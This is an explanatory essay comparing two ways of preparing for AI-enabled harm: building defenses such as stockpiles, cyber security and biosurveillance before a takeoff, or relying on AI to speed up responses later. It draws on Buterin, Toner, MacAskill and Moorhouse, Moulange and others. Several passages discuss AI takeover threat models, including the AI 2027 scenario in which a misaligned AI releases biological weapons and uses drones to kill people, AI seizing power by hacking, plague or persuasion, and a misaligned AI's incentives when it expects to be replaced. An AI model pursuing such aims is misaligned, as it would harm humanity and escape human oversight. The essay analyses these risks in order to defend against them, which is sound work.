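# Building Defenses Before an AI Takeoff or Responding During It

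## What the choice is

Advanced AI may give people new ways to do large-scale harm, for instance by helping them engineer a virus or break into the computers that run a power grid. AI systems may also do harm that no person intended. Societies can build protections against these dangers before they arise, or they can wait until a threat appears and rely on AI to speed up the response.

A health ministry that fears a pandemic can buy ten million respirators, the tight-fitting masks that filter the air a nurse breathes, and store them in a warehouse. It spends the money now, the stock ages, and the pandemic may never come, but if it does, the masks can reach hospitals within days. Or the ministry can keep its money and, once an outbreak starts, pay a factory that makes something else to convert its production lines. By then it knows what disease it faces and can buy only what it needs, but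 the disease spreads while the factory converts. AI could shorten the conversion, perhaps by redesigning the production line overnight or finding a substitute for a scarce filter material, though the new machines would still have to be delivered. If the outbreak is an attack, AI may also have helped the attacker act sooner.

A pre-positioned defense is a protection that someone has built, bought or agreed on before the threat exists. An AI-accelerated response is defensive work that begins once a threat is visible and that AI speeds up. Each has a lead time, the time from deciding on a defense to having it working where people need it. For the ministry, the lead time ends when a nurse is wearing a mask that fits, which may be well after the warehouse is full or the factory has shipped its first box. If the ministry buys early, it still has to wait, but the wait happens before anyone is sick.

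### Takeoff, and why a smooth one can still be short

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It could last months or decades, and the words "slow" and "fast" have caused much confusion about it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares several definitions. In one, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades. A takeoff could therefore count as slow even if only five years passed between the start of the four-year doubling and the end of the first one-year doubling.

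Speed and continuity are separate properties of a takeoff, according to a textbook from CeSIA, a French center for AI safety. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the last, but new systems can still arrive in quick succession. Suppose the first system takes twelve months to build and each one halves the time needed for its successor. The second then takes six months, the third takes three, and all the later ones together fit into the three months after that. Physical limits would break the pattern at some point. But a defender who saw the first system take a year and planned on one new system a year would be badly wrong by the end of the second year, without having seen any sudden jump in capability.

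*Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively suggests that smooth takeoffs would be shorter on average than sharp ones. AI helps build better AI throughout a smooth takeoff, while in a sharp one developers tend not to apply AI seriously to AI development until near the end.

The same arithmetic affects the size of a lead. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the halving example, a rival one month behind is a twelfth of a step behind during the first year and several steps behind near the end.

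A continuous takeoff gives defenders practice, because weaker versions of a problem appear before the dangerous one. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Developers who discover one today can fix it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to find and fix every weakness before deployment, because the next system could be too powerful to modify safely.

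Practice helps people only as fast as they can learn from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI will more likely than not drive a century of technological progress in a decade. To show how this would affect decisions, the paper imagines the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his reply to Khrushchev. People would not think ten times faster in such a decade, so the paper also compares it to a world where technology moves at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

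The speed-up would also be uneven. The paper predicts that it would be greatest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller in fields limited by slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A defense that now takes three years because of clinical trials and procurement rules may still take nearly that long, even if the threat it is meant to counter arrives within one year.

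### Four dates

For any one dangerous capability, say the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, four dates matter:

- when people can clearly foresee the capability, for instance because a developer's own tests show its models getting close;
- when a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, first has it;
- when it is widely available, most obviously through an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so that its developer can no longer withdraw access;
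- when the defense works.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the first three in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. In 2025, she thought there was already clear foresight of models that help novices create known pathogens. She pointed to the safety documentation for the Deep Research tool, in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do this.

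Frontier models get a capability before other models do because the first system to reach a given level is expensive, and the same level then becomes cheap. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows the same effect in prices. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments in which developers bill for text. Less than three years later, a faster and better model cost about $0.04, a five-hundredth as much.

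Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have before a foreseen capability becomes widely available. If their defense isn't working by the end of the buffer, attackers will have a period when they can use the capability against inadequate defenses. AI can change both how long defenders have and how long they need.

These dates can be hard to pin down in practice. Toner raises the possibility that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then be foreseen, first appear and become widely available almost on the same day. The defense date is also unclear, because a software fix exists once the vendor publishes it but doesn't protect a water utility until the utility installs it.

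### Misuse and takeover

Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as a criminal group using a model to write malicious software or a terrorist using one to make a virus. In a takeover, AI systems themselves gain control at humanity's expense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes that risk as the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI is both misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and able to overpower humanity.

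Defenders face different deadlines for misuse and takeover. Misuse by terrorists or criminals becomes likely as a given level of capability spreads, so defenders can use the months or years between a frontier model reaching that level and the capability becoming widely available. A single system with the necessary abilities could attempt a takeover, possibly while still inside the company that built it, so the time to prepare ends when a frontier model first has those abilities. Toner excludes takeover from her argument for a similar reason. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

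A seizure of power by the people who control an advanced AI has features of both misuse and AI takeover. It is misuse because people choose it, but like an AI takeover, it could come from the most advanced systems before their capabilities spread, leaving no warning period.

The separation also affects which defenses work. Against misuse, defenders may be able to use a stronger AI than the attackers have. Toner mentions the argument that a future GPT-6 could guard against attacks made with GPT-5, and she accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases. Against takeover, the strongest AI may itself be the attacker, so a defense that relies on it to write software patches or design vaccines assumes that it can be trusted, which is what is in doubt. Some protections partly work in both cases. A respirator filters a virus whether a person or an AI system arranged its release. But a capable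 AI system that planned around human defenses could learn that masks had been stockpiled and attack in some other way.

### Where the idea of ordering technologies comes from

The idea that a society might choose which technologies to develop first is probably very old. The book chapter *Differential technology development* cites the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, as a possible early case. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Michael Nielsen (2024) traces the modern term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

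Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built somewhere even if it is banned, and that with something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. He proposed a policy he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

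Twenty years later, a mostly Oxford-based group tried to make the idea usable for policy. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) took the spread of low-emission energy as its model and asked which technologies to delay and which to advance to reduce a specific risk. It distinguished risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. If the risk-increasing technology is a machine that prints DNA to order, a safety technology changes the machine itself, for example so that it refuses the sequences of dangerous viruses. A defensive technology, such as a respirator, limits the damage. A substitute gives researchers the same benefit with less risk. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), changed the name and stated that the approach is useful in practice only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do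 and can change when it arrives. It concluded that both are sometimes possible.

Buterin took up the principle in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) and credited the Oxford researchers with explaining it well. He called his version d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and differential. He added the political part because he saw too many plans to save the world that gave a small group extreme and opaque power. He wanted technologies that favor defense without concentrating control. In *d/acc* (2025), he described the whole program as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

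### Four positions

Some people want to build pre-positioned defenses now, so that they work before the dangerous capability is widely available, like the ministry's masks in their warehouse. Others would leave the problem to later AI systems, which they expect to do the defensive work faster and better than people can today, an approach called punting in the literature. A third group would prepare to respond by paying now for disease monitoring, trained staff and a factory that can switch production quickly, and would choose the particular defense once they know the threat. A fourth would restrict or slow AI itself, so that the dangerous capability arrives later or reaches fewer people.

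Restriction takes two main forms. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous capabilities away from people likely to misuse them. A halt would stop developers from building the most dangerous systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to halt development. Its list of risks begins with human extinction caused by misaligned AI and also includes misuse. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for a more conditional version, "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows the need.

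Bostrom held several of these positions at once in 2002. He wanted to delay dangerous technologies and to have defenses deployed before offensive capabilities spread. He also recommended getting superintelligence early, despite its dangers, partly because it would shorten the period of vulnerability between the invention of a destructive nanotechnology and the deployment of an adequate defense.

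## The case for building defenses now

One argument for building defenses early is that many people will eventually be able to make or run a dangerous model. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite these figures to argue that controls on developers will become harder to run, because governments would have to oversee ever smaller companies and perhaps one day individual citizens. Controls can also fail because users find ways around a model's safeguards and thieves can steal the model itself. Securing a hospital's computers, by contrast, gives it some protection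 whichever model an attacker uses and whoever trained it.

### What Buterin wants built

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four kinds. Physical defense includes missile interceptors, but he thinks people underrate infrastructure that keeps working under attack, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Biological defense includes vaccines, rapid tests, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. Cyber defense protects computers, for instance with a chip that keeps part of a phone secure even if someone hacks the rest. Info defense helps people judge claims when even reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is. His favorite example is Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on the social network X and favors those that users across the political spectrum approve.

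In all four areas, he would rather make targets harder to hit than hunt attackers. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to find each hacker, and if vaccines arrive quickly, they have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease. His preference comes partly from advising Gitcoin Grants, a funding scheme in which the public helps decide which projects get money. He proposed letting people pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many participants hated it. He concluded that groups handle punishment much worse than reward, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. Better defenses mean fewer decisions about whom to punish. He accepts that this approach won't work everywhere, and says he doesn't want a world where everyone has to wear body armor.

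His 2025 essay describes how this might look in 2042. A new virus appears, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. Because buildings already filter their air, this is enough to shrink the outbreak and end it within two months. In this scenario, people build most of the protection years before the virus exists, but they still need a fast response to stop the outbreak.

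Buterin also addresses the objection he found most compelling, that there may be no time for this approach. The argument is that if AI that matches people at most work is three years away and superintelligence another three, accelerating good technologies won't be enough and someone has to slow the bad ones. He had told 80,000 Hours that his own estimates ran from five years to 500, so he wanted some work suited to short timelines and some to long ones. In the 2025 essay, he proposes two ways to gain time.

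The milder measure is legal liability. He would consider holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable, along with users and developers, if an AI system used that equipment to do catastrophic harm. A water company that might have to pay for what an AI did with its servers would have a strong reason to secure them beforehand. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week, and the signatures would cover every chip or none. He wants to use the time gained to build defenses, and he calls both measures stopgaps because a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

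He also matches defenses to the ways an AI system might take over: cyber defense if it hacks computers, biological defense if it releases a plague, and info defense if it persuades people to trust it or distrust each other. These defenses are most useful against an AI that has to fight or trick its way to power, and less useful if people hand over power because the AI seems to do the work better.

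### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI companies affect the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues focus more on what they call adaptation, which assumes those steps will happen and tries to reduce the damage. Society can adapt by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying what follows.

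One example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to particular people to get into a company's systems. Suppose the company makes weapons and the criminal uses a language model to write the emails. If an employee falls for one, the criminal can steal its weapon designs and sell them to a hostile state, which might copy a weapon or learn how to defeat it.

The company can help avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government can help by making punishment likely enough to deter criminals. The company can defend against the attack by training its staff, installing software that flags suspicious messages, and restricting the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. It can remedy a theft by keeping false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer doesn't know which designs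 to trust. Stolen documents are often of little use without people who know how to apply them, so the government can also make it less attractive for engineers to work for the buyer.

Nearly all of these defenses have to be in place before the first email arrives. That includes the remedy, because defenders have to plant false documents before the thief leaves. None of the defenses requires knowing which AI model the criminal will use.

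They apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control without an attack. Companies, governments and armies give more and more decisions to AI systems because these look cheaper or better, until people can no longer oversee them. Regulators could keep AI out of high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials for new drugs. Laws could require a person to take part in certain decisions and protect employees who report problems. If a system still did harm, a government agency could remove it from its role, roughly as antitrust authorities act against companies.

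The authors offer these as illustrations and make no claims about how well they would work. The remedy looks weakest, because it assumes that people still have the power to remove the system. The company and the government are still there to repair the damage after a phishing attack, but there may be nobody able to do so after a takeover, in which case the outcome would depend on what people had done beforehand.

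### Why markets may not supply enough

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues in its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a 2025 collection of project proposals, that defense needs a special push, even though companies already sell security software and vaccines. Markets tend to undersupply things that benefit people who don't pay for them. A network that detects new diseases early protects everyone, including people who never paid for it, so its owner can't charge for most of its value. AI companies have some reason to prevent misuse of their models, but an engineered pandemic could harm the public far more than it would harm the companies.

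Richard Moulange gives an example from the drug industry in his 2025 essay on biological defense, *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine based on the same technology.

IFP also argues that people can change the order in which inventions arrive. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help attackers or defenders, and its effect depends heavily on who gets to use it first. AI improves fastest in fields with plenty of data and few slow experiments, so a government could bring some defensive uses forward by releasing unreleased scientific data held by its agencies.

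IFP cites two programs as evidence that governments can steer technology. The Human Genome Project put genetic sequences in the public domain and helped prevent broad patents on them. Operation Warp Speed, an American program, helped produce a COVID vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than usual. Buterin makes the same point with the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and with solar panels, which got cheap after decades of deliberate research and subsidy.

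Warp Speed is an awkward precedent for building early, though, because the government launched it after COVID had spread. It shows that public money can make a defense arrive much sooner, but people who prefer to wait and respond can cite it just as well. Solar is a better precedent because work on it began decades before it could compete on price.

IFP would also leave some defenses for later. Mathematically proving the security of all the software in critical infrastructure, for example, would be prohibitively expensive today, but AI may soon make it affordable. Before building that kind of defense, IFP would fix the slow government purchasing rules that would otherwise delay it.

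### A case that needs no takeoff

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, favor building defenses early, although they don't expect a takeoff. They are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy slowly because companies take years to reorganize around a new tool. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that attackers don't face this delay, since they can do harm without reorganizing anything. They recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

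The case for building defenses now relies heavily on the history of computer security. When the internet arrived, worms spread through networks and did billions of dollars of damage. Society responded by improving its defenses rather than restricting computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, wrote safer browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Some of the testing tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

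Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline, and government help might have reduced the damage. The precedent is also less reassuring if AI can replace the skilled people who operated earlier tools. For example, a fuzzer finds a crash, but a person still has to work out how to exploit it.

They want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which can't afford to do it themselves. They would also extend rewards for reporting flaws to systems other than technology companies' products. In biology, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and track access to dangerous materials. Much of this would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, since criminals already break into hospital computer systems and people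 could misuse biology without AI. This version of the case is the easiest to accept because it requires no forecast, but it is about misuse. Better-defended hospitals and laboratories might slow down an AI attempting a takeover, but the history of worms and browsers doesn't show that they would stop it.

Governments have done little of this so far, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the policy response "underwhelming". They blame this partly on the number of people who have to act. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and someone has to get warnings and advice to thousands of local organizations. Restricting a few AI companies may take only an order from the president, which makes nonproliferation tempting even to people who doubt it will last. The only recent effort they mention is a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cyber risks. Their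 preferred policy therefore depends on governments becoming good at something they have mostly neglected.

### Telling defense from offense

Programs like Buterin's ask people to choose technologies that favor defense, and critics doubt that anyone can make that choice reliably. The offense-defense balance usually means the ratio between the cost of an attack and the cost of stopping it. Suppose a gang can break into a hospital's network for $20,000 and the hospital would have to spend $60,000 to keep it out. Offense then has a three-to-one advantage. But both costs change if the attacker is an intelligence agency that can bribe a technician, or if the aim is to shut off ventilators instead of stealing records. Even one hospital has many balances, so it is hard to say what "the balance" in biology or cybersecurity would be.

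A defense can also make its owner more dangerous. A government that has vaccinated its own people against a pathogen has less to fear from releasing it. Missile interceptors, which Buterin counts as defensive, similarly worry rival countries because a country that can block retaliation risks less by striking first.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin accepts that any classification will be imperfect and that a technology's role can change over time. He compares "defense" to "freedom", a word people keep using although they disagree about borderline cases. His reply is fair for clear cases such as a hospital's backup generator, which is hard to use in an attack. It helps less with the technologies that funders argue about, such as AI tools that design proteins. A scientist can use one to make a protein that blocks a disease or, about as easily, one that makes the disease worse.

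Moulange calls protein design neutral but argues that neutral isn't good enough in biology, because attackers begin with an advantage. His reasons come from a study by the research organization RAND. A pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. One vial of a dangerous pathogen costs much less than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can also keep trying, while a single failure to stop a pandemic pathogen could be disastrous. Defenders have more money and better facilities, and they can mostly work in the open. But if a new tool helps both sides equally, these differences remain, and the attacker may still have the advantage.

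This breakdown is more useful than the conclusion that biology favors offense, because it implies that a good defense should be cheap per person, work against many pathogens and be in place before the pathogen spreads.

Moulange's example of a truly defensive technology is microbial forensics, which can show whether someone engineered a microbe and perhaps which laboratory it came from. He expects it to deter attackers who fear being caught. Buterin, who prefers to avoid hunting attackers, describes artificial plagues as impossible to trace. If Moulange is right that forensics can trace them, it would help deter governments and other groups with something to lose. It might not deter a terrorist who expected to die in the attack, or an AI system that expected to be in control afterwards.

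Moulange borrows two questions from Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, for choosing among technologies before they exist. How long would a major rival country need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it? How long would a terrorist group need, with the resources al-Qaeda had in the early 2000s? The answers will be guesses, but these questions are more specific than "Does it favor defense?" because each is about a particular kind of attacker.

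### From a slogan to a delivered defense

The other common complaint is that d/acc has goals but no plan. Moulange, who supports the idea, makes this complaint himself, writing that nobody seems to have got past the slogans. He uses the variant name def/acc and proposes three steps. A government first chooses the areas that matter most to its security and looks for technologies there that probably favor defense. It then develops some of those sooner or further than the dangerous and neutral ones. Finally, it plans how to get each one to its users, and carries out that plan once the technology works.

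Moulange thinks people neglect the last step most. Researchers often put a new AI tool's code online and announce that it will speed up vaccine development. They may not have asked whether vaccine developers need the tool, or whether it is better than what the developers already use. The developers may never hear of it, or may lose a month getting badly documented code to run. So he wants funders to check demand first, give intended users early versions, and measure whether the tool helps. Researchers already run randomized trials of how much AI helps students with laboratory biology, and he would like similar trials with professional defenders.

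Moulange also wants those defenders to get the newest models before other people do. Academics he knew had gone months without models that reason through a problem before answering, because they weren't on the paid plans. Colleagues who worked on pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. Early access is in tension with Buterin's version of the program, since it gives government laboratories and other chosen institutions more powerful tools than everyone else. Buterin worries about that kind of concentration, while Moulange worries more that the scientists designing anthrax treatments will have worse AI than a teenager with a subscription.

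The steps are a good start as a reply to the complaint. They treat a defense as finished when someone can use it, and they give a funder something to check. But Moulange says he is skipping over how to develop the chosen technologies, even though he calls this hard, especially in Britain, where many prototypes never become products. He also sets aside the worry that governments are bad at picking which technologies will succeed. His essay has no budget or timetable, so it can't show whether any particular defense would be ready in time.

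### What people have funded and built

Some money and work have gone into defenses under the d/acc name. According to 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First announced a def/acc program in 2024 that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has backed open-source vaccines, cheap tests and air-quality projects. Buterin reported in January 2025 that the vaccine work was making progress.

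He expects such work to remain hard to fund, because avoiding central control rules out many ways of making money from a product. Earlier schemes that let the public steer grants tended to become popularity contests. Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and competing AI models extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other projects.

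AI companies have helped defenders mostly by giving them access to models. Moulange praises Google DeepMind for giving trusted academic researchers early access to its biological AI, and notes that OpenAI promised in June 2025 to give vetted institutions versions of its models that are more helpful for biology. OpenAI has since set up Rosalind Biodefense, a program meant to speed up work on biological defenses. In cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI's grant program and Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organizations use a powerful model to find flaws in their software. They consider both important but insufficient on their own.

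IFP estimated in 2025 that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment received about $100 million a year and made up around 2 percent of published AI papers. The funding figure covers research on the dangers of AI, so it is a poor guide to spending on safer power grids or disease monitoring. The proposals in IFP's *The Launch Sequence* include using AI to rewrite vulnerable open-source code and sequencing genetic material on a large scale to spot new pathogens. When IFP published them, it was still looking for people to build them.

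## The case for waiting for AI to speed up the response

Some people who expect superintelligent AI think that almost everything depends on whether its developers can align it with their own aims. On this view, if the developers fail, the AI takes over, and it no longer matters whether anyone stockpiled masks or secured a power grid. If they succeed, people can ask the AI to solve their other problems. Alignment is therefore the only thing anyone needs to work on in advance. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this argument for deferring other problems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, then accept part of it and reject the rest.

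Some writers accept the case for waiting on certain kinds of work that AI will soon do much better, such as drug discovery. Suppose a company hires more chemists today to search for promising drugs by hand. They may find a few that help patients in the meantime. But if AI then transforms the search, it will soon find those drugs and many others, so the extra chemists will have made little difference except in the years before AI arrived.

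MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They calculate that if current trends last until AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers, AI research effort would then keep growing at least 25-fold a year. One year after the two were equal, AI could do a year's worth of the world's human research in about two weeks. So a year of work on a problem today may save only a couple of weeks later, at least if the problem mostly requires thinking rather than slow experiments.

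Early work matters mainly for what happens before AI can do the same work. If a drug arrives three years late, people who fall ill in those years go without it, but a defense against an engineered pandemic that is equally late may miss the only attack it was needed for.

### Dangers that arrive before the help

Waiting means relying on an aligned superintelligence, and some dangers may come before one exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI might start to distort public debate before anyone can use AI to govern AI well. They also worry that people who run a government or an AI company could seize power using AI of only intermediate ability. Those people would then control the more capable AI that came later, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. They think this risk probably comes before the risk of AI takeover, because it is easier for AI systems to take control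 on behalf of people who already have a lot of power than for themselves.

Engineered pathogens are a similar case, since a model doesn't need to be superintelligent to guide a novice through making a known virus. Solving alignment wouldn't remove this threat either, because even if one company aligned its own AI perfectly, a terrorist could use an older open-weight model.

Sometimes people can postpone a danger until AI can help them deal with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time, so that people could first use superintelligence to think about the hard question of how to govern space. Governments would still have to agree on the ban beforehand.

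### Opportunities that close

In other cases, the chance to reduce a danger comes well before the danger itself. Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many countries later build drone armies. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules written before a takeoff might still apply long after it. AI researchers can now influence companies by refusing to work for reckless ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

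Time lags are another reason to start early. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that much, because governments would still have to consult each other and agree. A minister who knows nothing about AI when a takeoff begins may not learn enough before making an important decision, even with an excellent AI tutor. The people in charge during a short takeoff may already have their jobs when it starts, because terms of office usually last years and finding a new chief executive can take months or longer.

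Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being first to build superintelligence and gaining control of everything. It might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources. The average outcome is the same, but the guarantee removes an 80 percent chance of ending up with nothing. The United States and China could therefore both gain by agreeing now that whichever country wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, because the winner would have no reason to sign afterward.

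The same applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. People who begin to see that they could be in that group will have more reason to disagree.

This exception is the hardest for a supporter of punting to answer, because once a country has won, no AI, however capable, can restore its uncertainty about the outcome. But an early deal has to bind a country that may later be strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very challenging, though they hope AI could help.

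### Making the help arrive sooner

Even people who plan to rely on AI can make it more useful by preparing now. Researchers can collect the data that a future system will need, or turn a vague problem into precise questions it can work on. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting AI help even a few months earlier could be enormously valuable during a takeoff, because so much would happen each month.

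Officials also have to be able to use AI's help. In 2025, a British or American civil servant who worked on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing and privacy rules and train their staff before the need is urgent. Getting leaders to listen may be harder. They already choose advisers partly for loyalty and personal acquaintance, and they might likewise follow AI advice only when they like it.

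Developers are deciding how their models should behave. An AI adviser could flatter a president, or it could question the president's plans and refuse to help seize power. Norms that developers set for today's models might carry over to much more capable ones. If only a few company leaders have access to the best AI advice, other people will struggle to hold them to account.

Even with these exceptions, MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for some technologies they expect late in a takeoff, such as nanotechnology and ways of shaping human preferences. They would still want at least a few people to become experts in them.

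### If defenders get the new technology too

The argument for punting also assumes that other preparation is useless if a superintelligence turns out to be misaligned. Buterin disputes this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025 as their best guess at the effects of superhuman AI over the next five years. In its worse ending, the United States races to beat China, and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 takes control. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the rest.

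Buterin expects AI to progress more slowly than the scenario does, but he objects instead to its assumption that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly as they are. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters in buildings by then. He thinks these measures, along with rapid tests and stronger immune systems, could stop every known airborne disease from spreading.

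This is a case for fast response because most of the installation would happen during the takeoff. Buterin expects a biological war against AI would still be extremely dangerous, and his measures wouldn't stop drones the size of mosquitoes. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. Deterrence would be weaker if the AI expected to lose that position anyway, for example because its developer was about to replace it.

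Buterin's reply depends on three conditions. The first is that local authorities, whether people or AI systems, run physical security and are not all controlled by the leading AI. He thinks governments might all depend on one contractor, such as the American software company Palantir, or might choose locally developed and open-source systems. They will make that choice over the next few years, so even this fast response depends on early decisions.

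The second condition is that the leading AI can't hack every country's defenses at once. Buterin thinks developers will eventually use AI to find security flaws before they release a program, though at first an attacker with exclusive access to such a tool would find many. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts, but argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking 2,400 times faster than people, can't produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This argument requires some of the copies to be working for the defenders, but in the scenario's worse ending they work for the attacker.

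Finally, the leading AI must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Buterin wants people's own devices to run AI that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. Anyone facing a superhumanly persuasive AI would then have help from an AI analyst that is only slightly weaker. He accepts that giving this to everyone within the scenario's timetable would be very difficult, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions.

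All three conditions are easier to meet if several groups have AI close to the frontier. Buterin says defense is unrealistic if one group gets very far ahead of everyone else. Someone must also have aligned one of the other AIs. Otherwise, the second-strongest AI may be no more willing to protect people than the strongest. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a rival with an aligned AI could deploy countermeasures in time but expects power to be too concentrated by then. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build such defenses beforehand.

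Because his defense depends on rivals, Buterin favors spreading AI capabilities and opposes racing to give one well-meaning group an unbeatable lead. If that group's AI proved misaligned, nobody could resist it. But spreading capabilities also helps attackers, which matters more for misuse than for takeover. A model almost as good as the best one can help a criminal break into a hospital's systems as well as help the hospital fix its software. Buterin's reply is mainly about takeover, and spreading capabilities to prevent one could shorten the time defenders have against terrorists.

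Buterin doesn't conclude that people should wait. He wants them to put much more effort into making the world harder to attack, and he would slow the development of superintelligence. He thinks its arrival would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware, with no exemption for armies. He calls both the scenario and his own arguments speculative.

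### Using AI to make AI safe

Supporters of punting leave people one big task: aligning superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, would hand much of that to AI as well. His paper *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes this the central part of "AI for AI safety", his term for using AI labor to help society handle increasingly capable AI. The term also covers using AI to evaluate risks, help governments coordinate, and strengthen defenses in the wider world.

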